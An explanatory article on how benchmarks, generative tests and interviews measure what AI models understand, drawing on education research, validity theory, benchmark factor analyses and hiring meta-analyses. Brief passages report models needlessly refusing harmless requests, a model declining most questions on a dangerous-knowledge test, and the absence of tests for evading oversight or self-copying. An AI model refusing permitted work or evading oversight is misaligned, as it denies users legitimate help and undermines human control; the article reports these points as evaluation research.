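# Interviews and benchmarks as tests of what an AI model understands

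## What do a benchmark and an interview each try to find out?

People who want to know what an AI model can do usually either test it or talk to it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, given to every model in the same form. In an interview, later questions depend on earlier answers. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text), and readers tend to take a high score as a sign that the model understands the subject. Schools and employers have long faced the same choice about people, and they have learned that a test and a conversation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person, as in a much-cited example from a mathematics classroom.

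Benny was a twelve-year-old in sixth grade. Since second grade he had learned mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and moved on once they scored at least 80 per cent on a test. He was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher thought him one of her best pupils. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes what Benny said when Erlwanger asked him to explain his work.

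Asked for 2/10 as a decimal, Benny wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers and then put in a point, so 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all came out as 1.5, which he accepted. To add decimals, he added the digits and then counted off as many decimal places as the two numbers had between them, so .3 + .4 became .07. Counting places this way is correct for multiplication, so he got 8 × .4 = 3.2 and .2 × .3 × .4 = .024 right. A teacher could have set him multiplication exercises all year without finding out that he added decimals the same way. He said that fractions alone had "100 different kinds of rules". He could justify his methods and kept to them under pressure, so he wasn't guessing.

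Benny passed tests that an aide marked against a key with one answer per problem. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2, so he concluded that most of his wrong answers were right answers in the wrong form. When he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase". The marking let him pass even though he thought that .3 + .4 was .07, and it also penalised him for equivalent answers that he understood were correct.

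The study covers one pupil and one interviewer, so it can't show how common such pupils are. The interviewing also took a lot of work. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, gave Benny remedial lessons, and came back five weeks later. Benny now wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, both correct. Then he added .3 and .4 and got .07 again. An interviewer who had stopped after the first two questions would have missed the error. Still, a single case is enough to prove that a pupil can score well while using a wrong rule, and that is a large part of why the study is famous. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite it, and about a quarter of the citations support the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding.

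"Understanding" needs a meaning that somebody can check. A workable one is that a person or a model understands a concept to the extent that the answers hold up under rewording, application, transfer to new cases and changed conditions. Benny had trouble with all of these:

- When the interviewer reworded .3 + .4 as 3/10 + 4/10, the answer went from .07 to .7, and Benny thought both were right.
- When he applied his rule to the heights of two boys, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, it gave 30.30 cm. He knew the total was 303.0.
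- When he met 4/11 after the remedial lessons, he said that nobody could write it as a decimal, because "you can only work with 10".
- When the conditions changed from decimals to pictures, 2 + .3 went from .5 to 2.3.

The definition is about competence. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying general ability, from performance, the behaviour someone observes, such as a test score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply that distinction to AI models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. A system with no conscious experience could fully meet the definition, and people who disagree about machine minds can still agree on whether a model answered correctly after a question was reworded. The definition also allows for degrees of understanding, which seems right, since Benny did understand halves and quarters fairly well.

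The worry now extends to adult experts. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the requirement to AI tools, which it says now make it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them.

### One concept, three formats

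*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the haiku as a running example of a concept, since rules determine which poems are haiku. In its schoolbook form, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables.

A benchmark might consist of a hundred short poems and an answer key that records whether each one is a haiku. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would get about 50 per cent. The test costs little to run, and every model gets the same poems, so their scores can be compared. Its weakness is that the haiku may differ from the other poems in ways besides their form. If all the real haiku mention a season and the fakes do not, a model can score 100 per cent without counting syllables.

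An interviewer might begin by asking for the definition. If the model gives it correctly, the interviewer shows it a poem of five, eight and five syllables and asks whether anything is wrong. If the model misses the long line, the interviewer asks it to count that line syllable by syllable. If it finds the line, the interviewer can try a harder case, such as a poem whose middle line ends in "fire", which some people pronounce as one syllable and others as two. Each question follows up on whatever looked weakest in the last answer, which is how Erlwanger got from 2/10 to the hundred rules. But this means the next model gets different questions, which makes the results harder to compare. A structured interview, with set questions and a set scoring guide for all candidates, restores some comparability but leaves the interviewer less free to follow up on weak answers.

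A generative test asks a model to produce a new instance, an edit or a work product instead of choosing among given answers. For example, the model might have to write a haiku about a parking fine or fill in the hidden part of an incomplete one, which is among the editing tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues describe. Guessing rarely works on such a test, but the answers are harder to grade. Although anyone can count syllables, the same researchers needed a majority verdict from hired experts to decide which model-written examples of psychological biases were good.

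These formats can overlap. A hundred haiku-writing tasks with a scoring rule are both a generative test and a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found free-response questions in 46.4 per cent of them and multiple choice in 40.0 per cent. It helps to distinguish two features that can vary independently: whether the next question depends on the last answer, and whether the candidate chooses an answer or produces one.

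A short exam is often enough to test whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may miss their mistakes, and a model could pass with what the paper calls potemkin understanding, where correct answers hide a wrong idea of the concept.

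All three formats test behaviour: someone asks the model a question and examines its output. Researchers can get a separate kind of evidence by studying the network's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output, to see how it represents a concept. A model's explanation of its own answer is behavioural evidence, even though it may sound like a description of those internal states, because the explanation is itself output. Beger and colleagues had models state the rule they were following, and found that the rule fitted the answer in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. This agreement makes the stated rules useful, but it doesn't establish which computation produced the answer.

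### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the ability it is named after (the "construct"). GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school word problems, is presented as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning, so its construct validity depends on whether doing well on those problems requires such reasoning. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence about construct validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, a child's score on an arithmetic test may be good evidence that the child can match the answer key but poor evidence that the child understands decimals.

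In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick also names the two errors that matter here. "Construct-irrelevant easiness" makes a score too high because stray clues in a question, or material the candidate already knows, let the candidate answer correctly without the ability being tested. "Construct-irrelevant difficulty" makes a score too low, as when a science test uses such hard prose that poor readers fail because they can't follow it.

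Beger and colleagues found both errors in a single experiment. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "above and below". The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Three reasoning models from 2025 had to give the rule as well as the finished grid. When the puzzles came as text, with numbers standing for colours, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 per cent, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved when shown the same puzzles as pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the idea was to pick the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by code number and took the second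 smallest. This gave the right answer but could fail if someone renumbered the colours.

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' grasp of the ideas, because they often identified the intended rule but then produced the wrong grid. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2 per cent of the puzzles and the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent.

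The comparison with people is rough. The researchers had to judge the rules by hand, and they could not classify about a fifth of the human rules that went with correct answers. Nobody has checked whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of pictures. But the finding that accuracy can mislead in either direction doesn't depend on that comparison.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also inflates scores. Messick's human example is a musician who "sight-reads" a piece already practiced at home. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, considers the problem especially acute for language models because their training data contain nearly the whole internet.

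Bias is error that systematically raises or lowers some candidates' scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as the hard prose lowered the poor readers' scores. Inconsistency is a separate problem of reliability, which is how far a measure gives the same result across occasions, questions or raters. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles, the overall rates barely changed, but the model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. Benchmark makers can average over many puzzles, so this variation should worry them less than it worries interviewers, who hear few answers and base the next question on each one.

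High reliability doesn't make a bad measure good. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that raters can agree perfectly about distorted material. Similarly, an aide with an answer key can score a bad test very consistently.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is good for

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters, such as university grades or job performance. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, which is 0 when the score has no straight-line relationship with the outcome and 1 when it predicts the outcome exactly. In hiring research, a correlation of 0.4 is respectable.

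Assume that scores and outcomes both follow the usual bell curve. Then:

- Of 100 candidates in the upper half on the test, about 63 will end up in the upper half on the job. With a worthless test it would be 50.
- Someone who beats 84 per cent of the others on the test should, as a best guess, beat about 66 per cent of them on the job. The 95 per cent range around that guess runs from roughly the 8th percentile to the 99th, and the chance that this strong candidate turns out below average is one in three.
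- An employer who takes only the top tenth of scorers gets a group whose average lies about 0.7 standard deviations above that of all applicants, or around the 76th percentile.

Squaring a correlation of 0.4 shows that 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes is associated with variation in scores. Such a measure is useful for picking many people out of a large pool, but it is a weak basis for judging any one of them.

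A correlation found in people doesn't carry over to models. Scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate with success in college, but Fauss points out that a language model with an excellent SAT score won't attend college. Someone has to choose an outcome that is meaningful for a model, such as how well it handles a company's customer enquiries, and then measure how test scores correlate with that outcome.

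Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a forecast beyond the measures already in use. Suppose a benchmark and an interview each correlate 0.4 with some outcome. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the best combination of the two correlates about 0.57 with the outcome. If they correlate 0.9 with each other, the best combination correlates only 0.41 with it, so the interview adds almost nothing to the benchmark even though it forecasts equally well on its own.

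## What do benchmark scores measure, and what do they miss?

An interview can improve on a benchmark only by revealing something the score doesn't, so it matters what the score measures. A benchmark's label is weak evidence of that. Researchers usually classify GSM8K as a test of reasoning and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as a test of knowledge, but the two could measure the same ability.

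### Why "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores hardly separate

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the standard check in 1959. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly, even when only one is multiple choice (convergent validity). Tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a school's two arithmetic tests correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with a spelling test, they seem to measure something the spelling test doesn't. If all three correlated 0.8, the school could still use them to find its strong pupils, but it would learn little from reporting arithmetic and spelling separately.

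In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 tested safety, including bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. The researchers had no trusted benchmark to compare the others with, because hardly anyone has validated one, so they compared groups of benchmarks, checking whether the reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other more than with the knowledge benchmarks. They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were too easy to separate the best models from average ones, and on the other four the ranking depended on which models followed the answer format.

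A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks or two knowledge benchmarks did. Summarization was the only capability whose rankings differed from the others.

A further check used the individual answers. Desai and colleagues took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers, and predicted the hidden ones from the rest. Their formula makes the chance of a correct answer depend on two numbers, the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

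P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When θ equals b, the chance is one half. They compared predictions using a single θ per model for both benchmarks with predictions using a separate θ for each benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were different abilities, the separate θs should predict much better. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate θs raised predictive accuracy by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two reasoning benchmarks, the gain was 0.016. The method can pick up a real difference, though. The gain was 0.062 when a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests was paired with one that tests whether they needlessly refuse harmless ones, because cautious models do well on the first and badly on the second.

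So a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. This doesn't mean that a model reasons and remembers by the same internal process, because many questions need both, as medical exam questions do, and developers tend to improve both at once. Desai and colleagues also made their comparison without first removing each model's overall ability, so they may have missed smaller differences.

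Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just have reasoned badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on the reasoning benchmarks than with scores on the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

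Question format also affects how models rank. The race and gender parts of one bias benchmark ranked models more similarly than the gender parts of different benchmarks did. SG-Bench's multiple-choice test about refusing harmful requests ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

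When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks only by whether they used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), the effect of subject vanished. But LLM judges graded nearly all the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so format and subject almost coincide, which weakens the result. The SG-Bench multiple-choice test is the only refusal benchmark that could separate their effects. Format still complicates comparisons between a multiple-choice benchmark and an interview. If the two give different results for a model, the reason may be that the model is better or worse at free answers, not that the interview includes follow-up questions.

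### One number behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The single dimension that accounts for much of this overlap is called the general factor, and it appears in AI models as well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as of 6 July 2026. On that date, 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) had results on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and all 66 pairs correlated positively.

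Factor analysis boils such a table of correlations down to a few underlying dimensions. It treats each score as a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder that belongs to that benchmark alone. With three factors, the score on benchmark j is:

score = λ₁ⱼf₁ + λ₂ⱼf₂ + λ₃ⱼf₃ + remainder

The weights λ (the "loadings") show how closely a benchmark follows each factor. The variance a factor accounts for is the sum of its squared loadings over the twelve benchmarks. Zhu got 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 for the three factors, so the first accounts for 7.79 out of a total of 10.45, or 74.5 per cent, of the common variance (the variance that the benchmarks share).

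Zhu used three factors to calculate the share because with one factor it would be 100 per cent by definition. The data supported only one factor, under the rule that a factor counts if it explains more variance than random numbers in a table of the same size usually would. The first factor explained as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, compared with 1.79 for random data. The second explained as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, below its random figure of 1.57.

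Earlier studies find a strong first factor but disagree about how many others there are. Zhu describes a study of 591 models in which the mean correlation between tests was 0.73, another of 29 models that found three factors, and another of 60 models that found eight. The count depends a lot on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

It is less clear what the general factor consists of. Release date accounts for about half of its variation (R² = 0.505). In a group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, height would correlate with vocabulary, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor reflecting age. Newer models likewise have better data and training methods, so many abilities improve together. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This fall is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations,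 and the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The general factor is probably less useful for choosing between two models from the same month than a leaderboard covering several years of releases would suggest.

### Two tests of whether a benchmark adds anything

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work. For example, GDPval rates models by comparing professional work products head to head, and τ³-Banking consists of multi-step banking tasks. These benchmarks would deserve a separate leaderboard column if they measured something the academic benchmarks don't. Zhu set the rules for deciding this before the analysis and applied two tests, which gave opposite results.

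The structural test is whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. After removing the date trend, Zhu used the random-data rule and found no group of benchmarks that share something beyond the general factor, so the work benchmarks failed the test.

To test whether one overall number is enough to forecast a score, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then three factors. The average explained 77.1 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores on work benchmarks, and the three factors explained 80.8 per cent. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and it was clear for three of the four work benchmarks.

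Both answers can be right, because a new factor has to stand out from the noise in a table with 96 rows, while an improvement in forecasts can be small as long as it is fairly consistent. The gain wasn't specific to the work benchmarks, since forecasts of the eight other benchmarks improved by a similar amount. It also depended on the method. The three factors gave better forecasts with linear methods, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with methods built on decision trees.

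The 77 per cent seems more important than the disagreement. Someone could have guessed most of what a work-like benchmark shows about a model from the model's average on the other tests. But Zhu used benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores, and none of them came from a real job. When GDPval was the hidden benchmark, the predictors still included the other three work benchmarks.

### Repaired benchmarks did not predict better

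Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, went a step further and tested whether benchmark scores forecast performance on separate tasks that should need the same ability. They chose common sense, and four popular benchmarks of it:

- In WinoGrande, the model works out what an ambiguous reference points to.
- In HellaSwag, it picks a plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
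- Social IQA is about people's intentions and reactions.
- Physical IQA is about how objects work and what people can do with them.

All four benchmarks have known faults, and researchers have published repaired versions. Two of the repairs, WinoWhat and Physical IQA-RUP, reworded the questions. The other two removed bad questions, which cut HellaSwag from about 10,000 questions to about 1,500.

For the outcome, Gevers and Daelemans assembled eight downstream tasks with between 31 and about 200 questions each. Three social tasks involved recognising a speaker's feelings, classifying sarcasm, and tracking somebody's false beliefs. Three others concerned what a speaker implies, presupposes or requests indirectly. The last two were about the timing of events in a dialogue and the physical consequences of a series of actions. They tested 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can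 download) from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the given options, rather than having the models write answers.

Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, whose ranking correlated only 0.351 with the ranking on the false-beliefs task, compared with 0.883 for the original WinoGrande. For the other three pairs, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable sign that repair made the benchmark better at predicting that ranking.

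The originals didn't predict much either. Clear positive correlations appeared mostly for false beliefs and physical consequences, and those for sarcasm were less consistent. For implied meaning, some correlations were negative, so models that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the task.

Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each commonsense benchmark with the top three on each task. They measured overlap by dividing the number of models in both lists by the number in either, so one shared model gives 1/5, or 0.2, and two give 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap never went above 0.25, while two random lists would average about 0.08. A shortlist of three models based on a benchmark would therefore typically include about one of the three best for the task. Models also moved by an average of six places between the benchmark and task rankings, compared with seven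 to eight if 23 models were shuffled at random.

Some of the benchmarks' predictive power probably came from measuring general ability. Gevers and Daelemans added three control benchmarks that don't target common sense: one on grammar, one on mathematics and logic, and one on graduate-level science. Once they controlled for these scores and for each model's size and family, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With 23 models and that many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

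They also built a forecast from five families and tested it on the sixth. The commonsense scores clearly improved the forecasts for two tasks, and the best forecasts explained 48 per cent of the variance in accuracy on false beliefs and 45 per cent on physical consequences. The forecast for presupposition improved less. For speakers' feelings and sarcasm, every forecast was worse than guessing the average. The subject labels were of little use, as Desai and colleagues also found. Benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks on their own subject than with tasks on other subjects.

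These results may not hold for larger models, since none of the 23 tested is a frontier model. The downstream tasks are also short. With 31 questions, luck alone typically shifts a model's accuracy by about nine percentage points, and such noise pulls every correlation towards zero. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the presupposition task had the most questions, about 201, and still showed no significant correlation with the benchmarks. The results are consistent with Zhu's average of 0.79, because large benchmarks can share a strong general factor even if a narrow task correlates only weakly with it.

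### Leaked, reworded and broken questions

Some benchmark faults arise before anyone writes a question. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of benchmark papers define what they are trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6 per cent took at least some questions from existing benchmarks. Borrowed questions can limit what a benchmark tests. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on it wouldn't show how well a model handles large numbers.

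Only 16.0 per cent of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest have to guess whether a two-point lead is due to chance. This figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers papers up to 2024.

The best-known fault of benchmarks is contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in performance when researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and they think contamination is the likely cause. They also say that a popular benchmark can become a less reliable measure without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it. The new questions might also have been slightly harder, so a cleaner experiment would deliberately train a model on the test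 questions.

Contamination may distort claims about progress more than it distorts rankings. In a related paper, Zhu used benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the price index shifted by 0.49 log points a year. If contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same but the absolute scores become misleading.

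Rewording a question is a way to catch a model that has learned the question instead of the skill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends it as one of six principles borrowed from research on babies and animals. Mitchell (2026), in *Six Principles for Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in AI Models*, blames several such problems for the gap between benchmark performance and real-world ability. A longer account is Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In it the principles are:

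1. Watch for the human tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every explanation, and run control experiments that could rule it out.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Ask whether a failure comes from the task's side demands.
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis tried the third principle on letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, how should pqrs change?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on such analogies. Mitchell and Lewis then made up alphabets with some letters in a different order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are old now, and the result doesn't settle how current ones would do. Rewording a benchmark also doesn't always change how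 models rank. Gevers and Daelemans used two reworded benchmarks, and WinoWhat changed the models' ranking while Physical IQA-RUP largely didn't.

Mitchell's example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that the ability was genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight, because Hans was reading the questioner's face. Pfungst had to change the conditions to discover this, since more questions from the same people would only have produced more correct answers.

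Scoring can also be faulty. Caban describes an evaluation of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. It found faulty tasks in seven of the ten and faulty scoring in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks. Some of the LLMs used for scoring made arithmetic errors.

### How a faulty benchmark can hide an ability

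The same kinds of fault can make a model look worse than it is. On bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, Desai and colleagues told the models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed this instruction and wrote "West" got no credit, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The researchers noticed the problem and left bAbI out of their main analysis. On another benchmark they excluded, Llama 2 70B produced no answer that the scorer could read. Several of these benchmarks cut answers off after 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that began by explaining itself could reach the limit before giving its answer.

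Refusals cause a similar error. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. The score can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, which is the main thing to find out from a test of dangerous knowledge.

Side demands, like the hard prose in Messick's science test, can also hide an ability. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which the probabilities that several fairly small language models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same models did badly when asked directly whether a sentence was grammatical. For agents, the side demand may be a badly simulated customer. In a study that Caban reports, agents' success rates varied by up to nine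 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting models try again. An interviewer can do this on the spot. When a model answers "West", the interviewer can ask whether that is the whole route.

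These repairs don't help with abilities that nobody has written questions for. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that current benchmarks largely leave out several functions, including metacognition (roughly, awareness of one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility and learning over a lifetime. Caban cites a count of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. If models differ on abilities like these, a general factor calculated from today's benchmarks won't show those differences.

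### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are quick to run. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 20 minutes for each model on each benchmark. Erlwanger needed eight weeks of visits to understand one boy's arithmetic. Benchmarks can also include more questions than an interview, which makes their scores more precise. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 11 points with the 20 questions that an interviewer might have time for.

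Benchmark scores are also repeatable and comparable, as long as the set-up stays the same. Desai and colleagues compared their scores with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project that had shown the models worked examples first. The rank correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but it was 0.25 on the four where answer format mattered most. These figures are rough because only three models were in both projects. Artificial Analysis avoids much of the problem by running every model itself in the same way.

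Benchmark scores are also very informative about overall capability. Zhu could explain 77 per cent of the variation in scores from a plain average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, more than twice the 0.4 that counts as respectable in hiring. The comparison favours benchmarks, though, because an employer is predicting how well somebody will do a job, whereas Zhu was predicting how a model would do on another test.

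## How well do interviews and tests predict job performance in people?

Psychologists who study hiring have compared people's interview and test scores with their later job performance for more than a century. In the simplest design, an employer scores every applicant, hires some, measures their performance on the job, and correlates it with their original scores. That correlation is the hiring method's predictive validity.

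As a shortcut, many researchers test people who already work for the employer and collect their performance ratings at about the same time. This is called a concurrent study, whereas a predictive study starts with applicants and follows them. About 80 per cent of the studies behind the standard figures are concurrent, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Much of the argument about those figures is about the use of concurrent studies.

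A single study gives only a rough estimate of how well a test predicts job performance, because the sample is usually small. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the usual size at 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation between test scores and performance is 0.25, a study of 50 people could easily report anything from about 0 to 0.5 by chance. Until the late 1970s, most psychologists took this variation to mean that a test predicted performance in some workplaces but not in others. Schmidt and Hunter argued that chance and measurement problems explained most of it, and researchers began to pool the studies, a technique called meta-analysis.

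### What a supervisor's rating can show

The later outcome is usually a supervisor's rating of overall job performance, though some studies use sales or production records instead. A rating can cover the whole job, including help given to colleagues, which sales records don't show. But readers often can't tell what a rating covered. Sackett and colleagues point out that many studies describe the outcome only as an average over several items. In others, supervisors answer one general question, with no record of whether it covered anything beyond the assigned tasks.

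Ratings also mix ability with effort. In the US Army's Project A in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while an observer recorded each correct step on a checklist. Most soldiers probably tried hard for the short time they were watched, so the checklist came close to measuring what they could do. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, when a capable soldier may be bored and make less effort. A test of understanding is also meant to measure what somebody can do, so it may be better than its correlation with ratings suggests.

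Two critics, Cucina and Hayes, pointed out that cognitive ability tests predict how well people shoot a handgun better than they predict supervisors' ratings. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that ratings may miss important parts of performance and that there is little evidence about whether ratings measure what they are meant to measure. They use ratings anyway, because most of what psychologists know about hiring methods is based on them.

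Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only moderately, and common estimates of the correlation between their ratings are 0.52 and 0.60. Random error in the ratings lowers the observed correlation between interview or test scores and rated performance. To compensate, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between supervisors. Using the 0.60 estimate, an observed 0.25 becomes 0.25/√0.60, or 0.32. This corrects only for disagreement between supervisors, so if they all overrate likeable staff, that error remains.

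### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

Schmidt and Hunter's summary of 19 hiring methods became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023. They advised employers to start with a test of general cognitive ability, which was cheap, suited any job and had a validity of 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the meta-analyses behind such figures, added newer ones, and found lower values for most methods. The last column below gives the validity that a method should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

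| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Questions about a candidate's past, with scoring weights fitted to data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
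| Emotional intelligence, personality-based | – | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Assessment centre (simulated tasks, mostly for managers) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Situational judgment test (choosing a response to a problem at work) | – | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness, asked about behaviour at work | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Match between a person's interests and the job | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Emotional intelligence, ability-based | – | 0.22 | 0.16 |
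| Questions about a candidate's past, with scoring weights set by theory | – | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness in general | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The other four of the "Big Five" personality traits came out between 0.05 and 0.10, or between 0.12 and 0.23 when the questions were about behaviour at work. Eight methods have only a 1998 figure:

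- ratings by colleagues, 0.49
- a detailed review of past achievements, 0.45
- a trial period in the job, 0.44
- reference checks, 0.26
- points for training and experience, 0.11
- years of education, 0.10
- handwriting analysis, 0.02
- age, −0.01

Sackett and colleagues found too little information to revise these figures, and they distrust the 0.49 because supervisors in many of the studies behind it rated traits such as emotional adjustment, not job performance.

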